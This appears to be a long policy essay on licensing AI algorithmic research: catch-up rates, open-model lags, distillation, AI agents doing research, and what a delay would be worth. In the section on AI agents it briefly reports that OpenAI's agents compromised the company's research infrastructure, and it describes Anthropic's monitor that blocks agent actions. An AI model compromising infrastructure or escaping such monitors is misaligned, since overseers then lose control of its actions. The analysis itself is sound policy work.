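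Which rate applies depends on whether a dangerous system already exists. If one does, and others want to reproduce it with less compute, the catch-up rate applies, and a fixed compute cap could fail within a year or two. If the cap and the licence have kept everyone from building such a system, there is nothing to catch up with, and a rate closer to 2 or 3 is a better guess. A licence that slowed diffusion would also lower the catch-up rate, even if first discoveries came as fast as before.

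Estimates of progress also depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers, each with more compute than the last, that all use *mixture of experts*, a technique that runs only part of the model at a time. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which means no yearly progress. The series includes no new discoveries, so the apparent progress against LSTMs comes entirely from the growing compute.

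The MIRI draft sets its compute limit at 10²⁴ operations, about 77 times the budget that Gundlach and colleagues treat as typical for 2023. Anyone working just below that limit would have enough compute to get the full benefit of the transformer, so better algorithms could still defeat the cap. At about 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues think the total algorithmic gain over a decade may have been only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

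### How soon open models catch up

The lag between closed models and *open-weight* models, whose parameters anybody can download, is some evidence of how quickly capabilities spread, whoever had the ideas. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months.

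Later figures vary with the task. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in October for finding and exploiting software weaknesses. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested a slightly older open model in the same field and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier releases. The newest figures are from the start of December, when Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo.

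A model can score well on tests without being useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement over its release, and that this changed only with the open models of mid-2026. The claim is surely exaggerated, but it is a reason to treat the shortest lags with some suspicion, especially since developers can train models to do well on particular tests.

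Even so, most of these lags are well under a year, though that is not enough to conclude that unlicensed groups would match any licensed discovery within months.

#### Why the lag is not a rediscovery gap

Rediscovery is only one of the ways a company can catch up. According to Epoch AI, followers also read papers, hire from the leading companies, pick up gossip and reconstruct methods from what the leaders have made public. They can also train on answers from a leader's model, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing this with its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

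Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation, which means training on a leading model's outputs, lets a follower use several times less compute. Rediscovering an algorithm doesn't provide this saving, because it depends on access to the leading model. A licence that prevented that model from being built, or the public from querying it, would remove the saving.

Followers also do much of their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. If a final training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a company that is four months behind has only one month after the leader's release to learn the method and prepare. Many followers must therefore have been working on similar ideas already, or have heard about the leader's before the release. Only the first possibility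 supports the futility argument, and the lag doesn't show which one occurred.

A company's lag depends on its fastest route to a method. Suppose a company could rediscover a method in five years, work it out from published papers in one year, or copy it through distillation and new staff in four months. It would be four months behind. If a licence closed the fastest route, the lag would grow to a year, and if it closed the second route too, to five years. Another company might also be able to copy the method in four months but need only five months to rediscover it, so the same licence would delay it by one month. Both companies are four months behind today, so we can't tell from the lag which of them is typical.

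Many of the companies that release open models have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, so some of their lag may be time spent waiting for chips. They may have had an idea for months before they could use it, in which case the lag would be longer than the rediscovery gap. The lag also depends on which companies decide to release their parameters, so it can change even when the research hasn't. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones.

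Longer lags in the past are no easier to interpret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts that an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after o1-preview. Followers may have become better at research, or the reasoning method may have been easier to imitate once people knew it worked.

A more informative test would be to close one of the routes and see how much the lag grows. Something like this may be under way, since the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic and others have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag, which Mozilla had estimated at three to six months in September 2026, could grow to nine. If it does, that will be evidence that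 copying and rented chips had kept the lag short. But the nine months is only a forecast so far, and both restrictions began at about the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate.

A longer lag need not keep growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheaper systems catch up with expensive ones, and assumes that every developer benefits from better algorithms. It allows that leading companies may keep some improvements secret, which would slow the others substantially. But the cheaper systems still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continues to reach everyone.

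## Who could make the discoveries: people, hardware and AI systems

The waiting-time example assumed that 20 groups were looking for an idea, but the real number depends on the idea. Only a few companies can test a method that runs on thousands of chips, while a student might find a better way of doing a small calculation. AI systems now do some of the searching too, so a list of people no longer covers the whole research pool.

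### How many people could advance the frontier

Scher and colleagues reached their figure of 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies mostly by counting names. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135, and reports on four other models list 1,103 between them. They rounded the total of 2,708 up to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't give enough detail to count. They also looked at wider and narrower groups:

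| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | One laboratory head's guess in an interview |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Lists of contributors, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance figures |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a site for sharing models, and students on an online course |

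The smallest figure is the least useful for judging a licence. It comes from David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who was estimating how many people he would trust with "a giant dollar amount of compute". Someone he wouldn't trust with that much compute might still find a better training method. The 5,000 figure is also rough, because it includes engineers who don't look for new algorithms and is probably out of date, given how quickly those companies were hiring.

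More than 13,000 people had approval under the American rules on dangerous pathogens, so licensing several thousand people would not be unusual. A licensing authority could probably register 5,000 AI researchers, and perhaps 70,000, but not tens of millions. Licensing could therefore cover most of the people who might make the discoveries only if most important ideas come from the smaller groups.

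The best evidence on where ideas come from is a list that Barnett (2025) compiled for a different purpose in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. It contains 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, that Meta used in its Llama 3 models or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett attributes 29 to companies and seven to universities. American groups produced 22, Chinese groups produced six, and two were joint work between the United States and Europe. The other six came from Britain, Canada, Germany and Singapore.

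An American licence would therefore have covered roughly two-thirds of these innovations, and a joint American and Chinese one about five-sixths. A licence that applied only to companies would have missed FlashAttention, a university project that most developers of leading language models now rely on. But the list shows only who published each idea first. If the Americans had been unable to work on their 22 innovations, groups elsewhere might have found some of them a little later. Barnett also warns that companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations he found in its model, so the list probably overstates China's share.

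### A small group that nobody notices

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that progress towards human-level AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results online. He doesn't expect the decisive idea to come from the people who build today's language models, so he would consider most of these counts irrelevant. He thinks many of the toy-model researchers sincerely believe that their work makes AI safer, and describe it with words such as "controllability" and "robustness". He expects regulators to believe them too, so a licensing official might approve the research that Byrnes fears most.

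An inspector would also find little. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until at most two years before it far surpasses people. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough for it, and that training it to an adult human level would take a couple of weeks. The group that built it might have no data centre, customers or outside investors.

Scher and colleagues partly agree. They think that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a new kind of AI without being detected.

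Such a group might not succeed soon, and a licence that reached the few people able to make progress could still delay the discovery for a long time. But once somebody finds the algorithm and others learn how it works, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. Licensing research would then do almost nothing to contain it.

Byrnes holds a minority view. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superhuman AI. He may still be right, but nobody has built a system that could confirm his figures for hardware and training time.

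### How much hardware an idea takes

Barnett read the papers that introduced 36 language model innovations and, for each paper, added up the operations used to train every model it reported. He also noted the capacity of the hardware. The training in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, one H100 could repeat all of that training in about half a day.

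Barnett measured operations and hardware separately because some ideas need a lot of one and little of the other. Suppose a researcher finds a faster way to divide a calculation among hundreds of chips. The answer is mathematically the same as before, so the researcher doesn't need to train a whole model to check it. A few training steps are enough to measure the speed, but running them takes all the chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, and one of those nine used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

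Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under two very strict compute caps. One cap was the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other was the capacity of eight H100 GPUs. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress" and probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

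Chips are easier to find than ideas, so an authority might require a licence only from people who own many chips. On these figures, a threshold of eight H100s would leave about half of past innovations open to people without a licence. Combining the two caps would leave fewer open. A count from Barnett's list suggests that only about 14 of the 36 innovations would have satisfied both, though the transformer is one of them.

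#### What the figures leave out

The largest omission from Barnett's figures is failed experiments. Researchers usually try many things that don't work and publish the one that does, so the figures are a lower bound on the compute they used. Correcting for this has a limited effect on how the innovations compare with GPT-2. If training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, 21 of the 36 innovations took fewer, and 15 still would have if each had needed ten times its published compute. Nine of those 15 needed almost no operations, and the other six needed very little compute.

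Barnett also counts only the paper that introduced each idea, not the earlier research it built on or later tests at larger scale. He had no hardware figures for 13 innovations, most of which came from companies. Several of the 13 were among those that used the most operations, so his estimate of the share that would have fitted on eight H100s may be too high. His list also excludes secret methods and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

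The caps would be less effective than they look, because researchers with fewer chips could run them for longer, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising experiments sooner. Others could have found the same idea with less compute than a rich laboratory used.

#### The rising cost of new ideas

Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips can't explain all of the rise.

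The most compute-intensive innovation on the list, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several words at once, took 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could repeat this work in about nine months at the speed the treaty assumes. If the trend continued to 2028, however, a typical innovation of this kind would take about 10²⁴ operations and the capacity of 1,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need two years for the operations alone. Barnett thinks caps at around the 2028 levels might slow algorithmic progress.

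That projection is weaker evidence than the counts of past innovations, because it assumes that new ideas need more compute. Leading laboratories have bought far more chips, and a researcher with 1,000 available has little reason to use only eight. Under a strict cap, the compute used for a typical innovation might fall because researchers would look for ideas that need less.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

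A small group might not recognise that a cheap idea is valuable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into *compute-independent* ones, which help about equally at any scale, and *compute-dependent* ones, which help little or do harm until a developer uses a lot of compute. It compares methods by how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer one.

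From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. They found much smaller gains for compute-independent methods, including about 1.7 times each for rotary embeddings, which represent the order of words, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. So a hardware limit would leave many modest improvements available but could reduce the value of the largest ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest the same.

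Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together saved a factor of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger, so the savings depended on scale. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and roughly broke even on the larger one, with reported gains slightly below 1.

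Those last two figures are puzzling because both methods finished with a lower error on the larger model than the standard version did, which by the researchers' definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Training also stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run takes about 600,000. The experiments are therefore a weak test of the researchers' classification, though the idea behind it is sensible.

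The transformer took little compute to discover but was most valuable at scale. A group with 16 chips could invent something like it, but might try it on a small model, see little benefit and give up. If a large company had already published results showing that the method worked at scale, the small group would know to persist. Restricting publication could therefore keep a small group from using even an idea it had thought of itself.

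### What AI systems can do as researchers

AI companies increasingly give research tasks to *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Most of the evidence about how well agents perform comes from the companies that make them.

Anthropic rates AI's involvement in its research and development work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely on its own. In August 2026 it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defines this level, AL4, as Claude being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, AI does at least large parts under close direction. Anthropic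 says Claude works fully autonomously on none of it. The ratings are Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same report found that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had intervened at least once in more than half of them. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

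OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the software that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not all be due to better models.

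Completing tasks is only part of research, and a licence is mainly meant to delay new ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes whom OpenAI's researchers credited with new ideas in the November report. The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

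The best independent test is a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026). It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the two papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

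This is close to a direct test of rediscovery. The agents couldn't look up the answers, so if they had found them, each would have been an independent discovery made soon after the first. They also started with a question that somebody else had chosen as worth asking, an advantage real rediscoverers usually lack. But the test covered only two papers and took place in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

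AI systems have already become much better at reproducing published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Outsiders may therefore need fewer skilled people to make use of a licensed laboratory's papers, which would make a licence that left publication unrestricted less effective.

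### When the searchers are software

A licence that lists approved people can't limit the pool if each of them can direct as many AI agents as they like. If a licence excludes 80% of researchers, but each remaining researcher uses agents that do as much useful work as four people, the pool is as large as before.

According to Business Today, about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That is six times the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for all the top companies together. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. These numbers overstate the growth in the pool of potential discoverers, because an agent that watches a training run is not looking for new algorithms, and copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

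When OpenAI staff were asked what their team would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of its headcount. If that is right, 60 people with these agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them. This is only a rough estimate, because the question was hypothetical and concerned research work in general, of which finding ideas is a small part.

But automated researchers could also be easier to control than human ones. They need chips to run, so in a heavily automated field a compute cap would reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. As long as the most capable agents run only in a few companies' data centres, licensing those companies would cover all of these agents. A government could require the companies to stop their agents from working on banned methods, but it could never control what 30,000 people think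 about.

Some of the tools for this already exist. Anthropic uses an automatic monitor to check every action on that internal platform before the agent can carry it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions made by its research and engineering agents. But it checks for unsafe behaviour. Forbidden research would be harder to recognise, because the same experiment might serve a permitted purpose.

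OpenAI's response to its own security failures is some evidence of what restricting an operator could achieve. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and the computing devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it imposed extra restrictions on GPT-6 Astra alone. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

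A company can therefore halt much automated work at once, but a narrow restriction may only redirect agents to other work. The restriction would be enough if that work were harmless, but it would cause only a short delay if the work led to the same algorithms by another route. The July failure is also a reason not to assume that an operator always controls its agents.

The arrangement would not last if capable research models became widely available. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. The parameters of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary external drive. If a company released a model that could do original research, or somebody stole one, small groups could run it on hardware that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Barnett thinks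 governments probably could not verify that every copy had been deleted. Open models are often less than a year behind closed ones, so licensing a few operators might cover most automated researchers only briefly, unless the licence also kept those operators from releasing such models.

### States and firms outside the licence

Some countries would probably refuse to take part, and firms or researchers could move there. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few experts could help such a country disproportionately, because so few people can advance frontier AI. Members of its proposed coalition would fund other work for former AI developers. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 that kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. Coalition members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to countries that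 refused to join, and threaten to arrest people who went abroad to do banned research. A company that relocated could also lose customers, because the coalition might ban imports of its AI services.

The team's main reply is that countries outside the coalition would lack chips. Coalition members would control the chip supply chain and stop selling to these countries, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Better algorithms could in principle cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but the team thinks this would take a country with little hardware "many years".

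Barnett's figures seem to contradict this, but both can be true. He thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the chips they already have are probably enough for research. A country in that position might still have too few chips to train a dangerous system with the better algorithms it finds.

The delay then depends on how fast the country can improve its algorithms. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations today and the country has 100 H100s. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, those chips could do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so the country needs algorithms 32 times as efficient before it can train the system in a year-long run. It would finish that run a little over four years from now if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or nine and a half years from now if it falls only 1.5-fold a year.

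The threefold rate comes from a period when researchers around the world shared many of their results. A country working mostly alone would probably be slower, but only if the coalition stopped publishing, since outsiders could otherwise read about its better methods. With fewer chips, outsiders need more algorithmic progress, and a licence that restricts publication slows that progress, so the two measures are more effective together.

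This reasoning is much less reassuring if the country outside is China. The team expects China to be a founding member and concedes that China is trying to build its own supply chain. China already has large numbers of chips and skilled researchers. Sanderson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a model that performed no better. The two models differed in many ways, so this doesn't mean that DeepSeek's algorithms were eleven times as good. DeepSeek's chief executive said that his company's problem was bans on shipping advanced chips, not money, but the company evidently had enough chips to train a model close to the frontier.

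## What a delay would be worth

Even if somebody outside the licence is certain to find an idea eventually, the delay before that happens could be valuable. Nobody has delayed a technology like AI and then measured the delay's value, so the evidence for this third reply consists of scenarios, calculations with assumed rates, and the judgement of people who study or build AI.

### How long until a small actor can afford it

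Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100 times as much compute as some small actor, such as a criminal group, can afford. Two trends close the gap. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to Barnett, and better algorithms cut the compute needed, by a factor of 3 a year on a common estimate. Together they make the actor's money go 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 times as far each year. The actor reaches the capability after t years, where 3.9 to the power t is 100. Taking logarithms gives

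t = ln 100 / ln 3.9 = 4.605 / 1.361 = 3.4 years.

The same sum gives the wait at other rates of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Combined with cheaper chips | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 4.605 / 1.361 | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.95 times | 4.605 / 0.668 | 6.9 years |
| None | 1.3 times | 4.605 / 0.2624 | 17.5 years |
| 60 times | 78 times | 4.605 / 4.357 | About 1 year |

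A licence that slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year would therefore delay the actor's success by three and a half years but not prevent it.

That would be a large effect for a licence to have. On a logarithmic scale, going from 3 to 1.5 cuts the rate of algorithmic progress by 63%. Under Jones's equation, the licence would at first have to exclude 63% of researchers if the duplication exponent is 1, and 92% if it is 0.4. But a small actor benefits only from methods it hears about, so limiting publication might slow it as much while excluding fewer researchers.

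The 60-fold rate applies when others are catching up with something already built. If a licence cut that rate by 63% too, the wait would rise by a year and a half, from about one year to 2.6. Licensing also gains less time the later it starts. If it began after two years of threefold progress, the gap would already have shrunk from 100 to less than 7. The actor would finish after 4.8 years instead of 6.9, so the late start would remove more than half of the delay.

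Any of these rates could change. A small actor that doubled its budget every year would need only 2.2 years without licensing and 3.4 with it. AI systems may also speed up the research. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If algorithmic progress also became twice as fast, so that each year brought a 9-fold gain instead of a 3-fold one, the wait without licensing would fall from 3.4 years to 1.9.

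### What its advocates would do with the time

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040*. It recommends delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a delay in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while people go on using the existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, governments hold AI at the level of the best human experts and let it spread through the economy. They keep that ceiling until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI systems reliably and to check that they have succeeded. Governments relax the limits only after that. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*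 that the delay would also give society more time to prepare.

This plan supports the claim that time is valuable, but it does not support secrecy. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The delay would come from the agreed ceiling and from each side's ability to destroy the other's computing hardware. A licence that restricted publication would undermine the plan's main way of checking compliance.

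Dario Amodei wants much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

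He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more now than it was then, because researchers have better models to study. In the calculation above, half of the three and a half years falls after the small actor has come within a factor of ten of its goal. That is the useful half for safety researchers, provided that somebody has a nearly dangerous system and lets them study it.

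Amodei's company would be among the first to need a licence, and he says that developers could keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. That is a reason to be careful with his estimate, which he states as a belief and does not derive. The AI Futures Project thinks the estimate is far too low. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

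Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, falls between them. He argues that if safety research needs more time than companies would otherwise allow, refusing to slow down means accepting the catastrophe. He thinks restraint could plausibly last a few years, perhaps longer, and he would spend most of that time on alignment research done largely by AI systems, since human researchers are scarce and slow.

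Carlsmith describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. He expects any version that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade, because somebody has to develop the method and produce enhanced people, who then have to do the work. A three-year delay would help that plan little, but it might be enough for Carlsmith's own.

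His plan also limits what the licensing authority can ban. The safety research needs capable AI systems and plenty of compute, and it can turn up ways to make AI more capable. An authority that banned everything resembling capability research would block the safety research it was trying to gain time for.

### The benefits arrive later too

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who shares that hope has to count the people who would die during a delay.

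Carlsmith uses a simple model to weigh the benefits of a delay against the harms. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay gives a typical living person a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives. The delay is worthwhile for that person only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about as much. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run survival would instead compare that reduction with the risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, which he puts at 0.1% a year.

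The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, uses 2.5% a year for living people, on the assumption that they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should usually last a few years at most. Extending the two men's rates to longer and shorter delays gives the approximate reduction in risk that each would have to achieve:

| Length of delay | At 0.1% a year | At 0.75% a year | At 2.5% a year |
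|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 points | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 3.5 years | 0.35 points | 2.6 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 years | 1 point | 7 points | 22 points |

Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at between 10% and 30%. At 10%, a ten-year delay would have to remove most of that risk to break even at the middle rate, and could not break even at Bostrom's. At 30%, it would need to remove about a quarter of the risk at the middle rate and about three-quarters at Bostrom's. So a long delay is easy to justify only for people who give future generations a lot of weight, as Carlsmith does, or who think the danger is great and falling fast. How fast the danger falls matters more than how great it is, because a year of delay gains nothing if a 50% risk is still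 50% at the end of it.

The best reply is that a delay need not postpone most of the benefits. During the slowdown in the 2040 scenario, expert-level AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy doubles roughly every year. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, adds that only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the middle of the decade. These figures are the project's own predictions, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. The weaker claim that companies and hospitals could keep adopting existing AI during a delay is more convincing, because they have hardly begun to use it.

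That reply fits a capability ceiling better than it fits licensing algorithmic research, because slowing the search for more efficient methods also keeps harmless AI expensive.

### The cautious stop first

People who obey a licence are likely to be more careful than people who ignore it. If only the careful ones stop, the next advance will come from someone who worries less about safety, and the delay may make matters worse.

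A licence solves this problem between companies in one country because it binds all of them. Voluntary restraint looks much less promising. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports typical answers of three months and a third, which means the company would give up about one month. This was only a show of hands, but many of those present knew the companies from inside.

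Between countries the problem is harder. Carlsmith works through an example with invented numbers:

| What the two countries do | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| You rush and build superintelligence first | 50% |
| Your rival rushes and builds it first | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If your rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too, since doing so lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and you would rather win. If your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have a strong reason to hold back. In a true arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Here, both racing and restraint can be stable, and expecting a rival to rush can lead both sides to rush. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would rush regardless.

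In September 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed inclined to slow AI development. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

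Lifland suggests a sequence of steps that would limit the harm from misjudging a rival. The United States would pause research as soon as possible, to show China that it was serious, and try hard to negotiate a shared slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The United States would lose some of its lead while it found out China's intentions, so it would still be ahead only if its lead was longer than the negotiations.

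### Less for outsiders to see

Some researchers would carry on in secret, and licensed laboratories might publish less. Academics would then have fewer new methods to check for flaws, and governments would know less about how close anyone was to a dangerous system. Secret work has undermined international agreements before. Carlsmith recalls that the Biological Weapons Convention had no effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it.

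A licence can also help a government learn more about a laboratory's research, because a licensed laboratory has to let inspectors in. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could examine a method and keep the government informed without publishing it, though academics would not learn about it.

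The arrangement works best within one country. Carlsmith points out that an international inspectorate would have to employ people from rival states. If American companies showed it their best methods, the American government would assume that China soon had them, and any secret Chinese project could use them at once. Inspection would then speed up the research it was supposed to restrain. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by publishing everything, but gives up any advantage from slower diffusion.

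Inspectors also could not find every unlicensed researcher. Carlsmith thinks a government that seriously enforced a ban at home would deter most people, as governments do with other forbidden research. But governments would need surveillance that he considers frightening in itself, much more so than monitoring chips, to be confident that nobody anywhere was working on algorithms. They would not need that confidence if licensing were meant only to slow research.

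### Chips that pile up in the meantime

Factories would keep making chips while algorithms were restricted. If the computing a dollar buys grows 30% a year, it will be 1.3⁵ = 3.7 times as much when an algorithm arrives five years late. On the same budget, someone who could have run 1,000 copies of a new system could instead run 3,700 from the first day, and the world would have seen fewer intermediate versions by then. Safety researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*.

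The small actor in the earlier example helps separate the possible causes of a sudden jump. Suppose a licence stops algorithmic progress for five years and then collapses. By then, cheaper chips alone have reduced the gap from 100-fold to 27-fold. If nobody has worked on algorithms, progress resumes at its old pace and the actor needs another 2.4 years, for a total of 7.4. But if a secret project has kept improving its algorithms threefold a year and its methods leak the day the licence ends, those methods are 243 times as efficient as everybody else's. The actor could immediately afford the capability nine times over, only 1.6 years later than without the licence.

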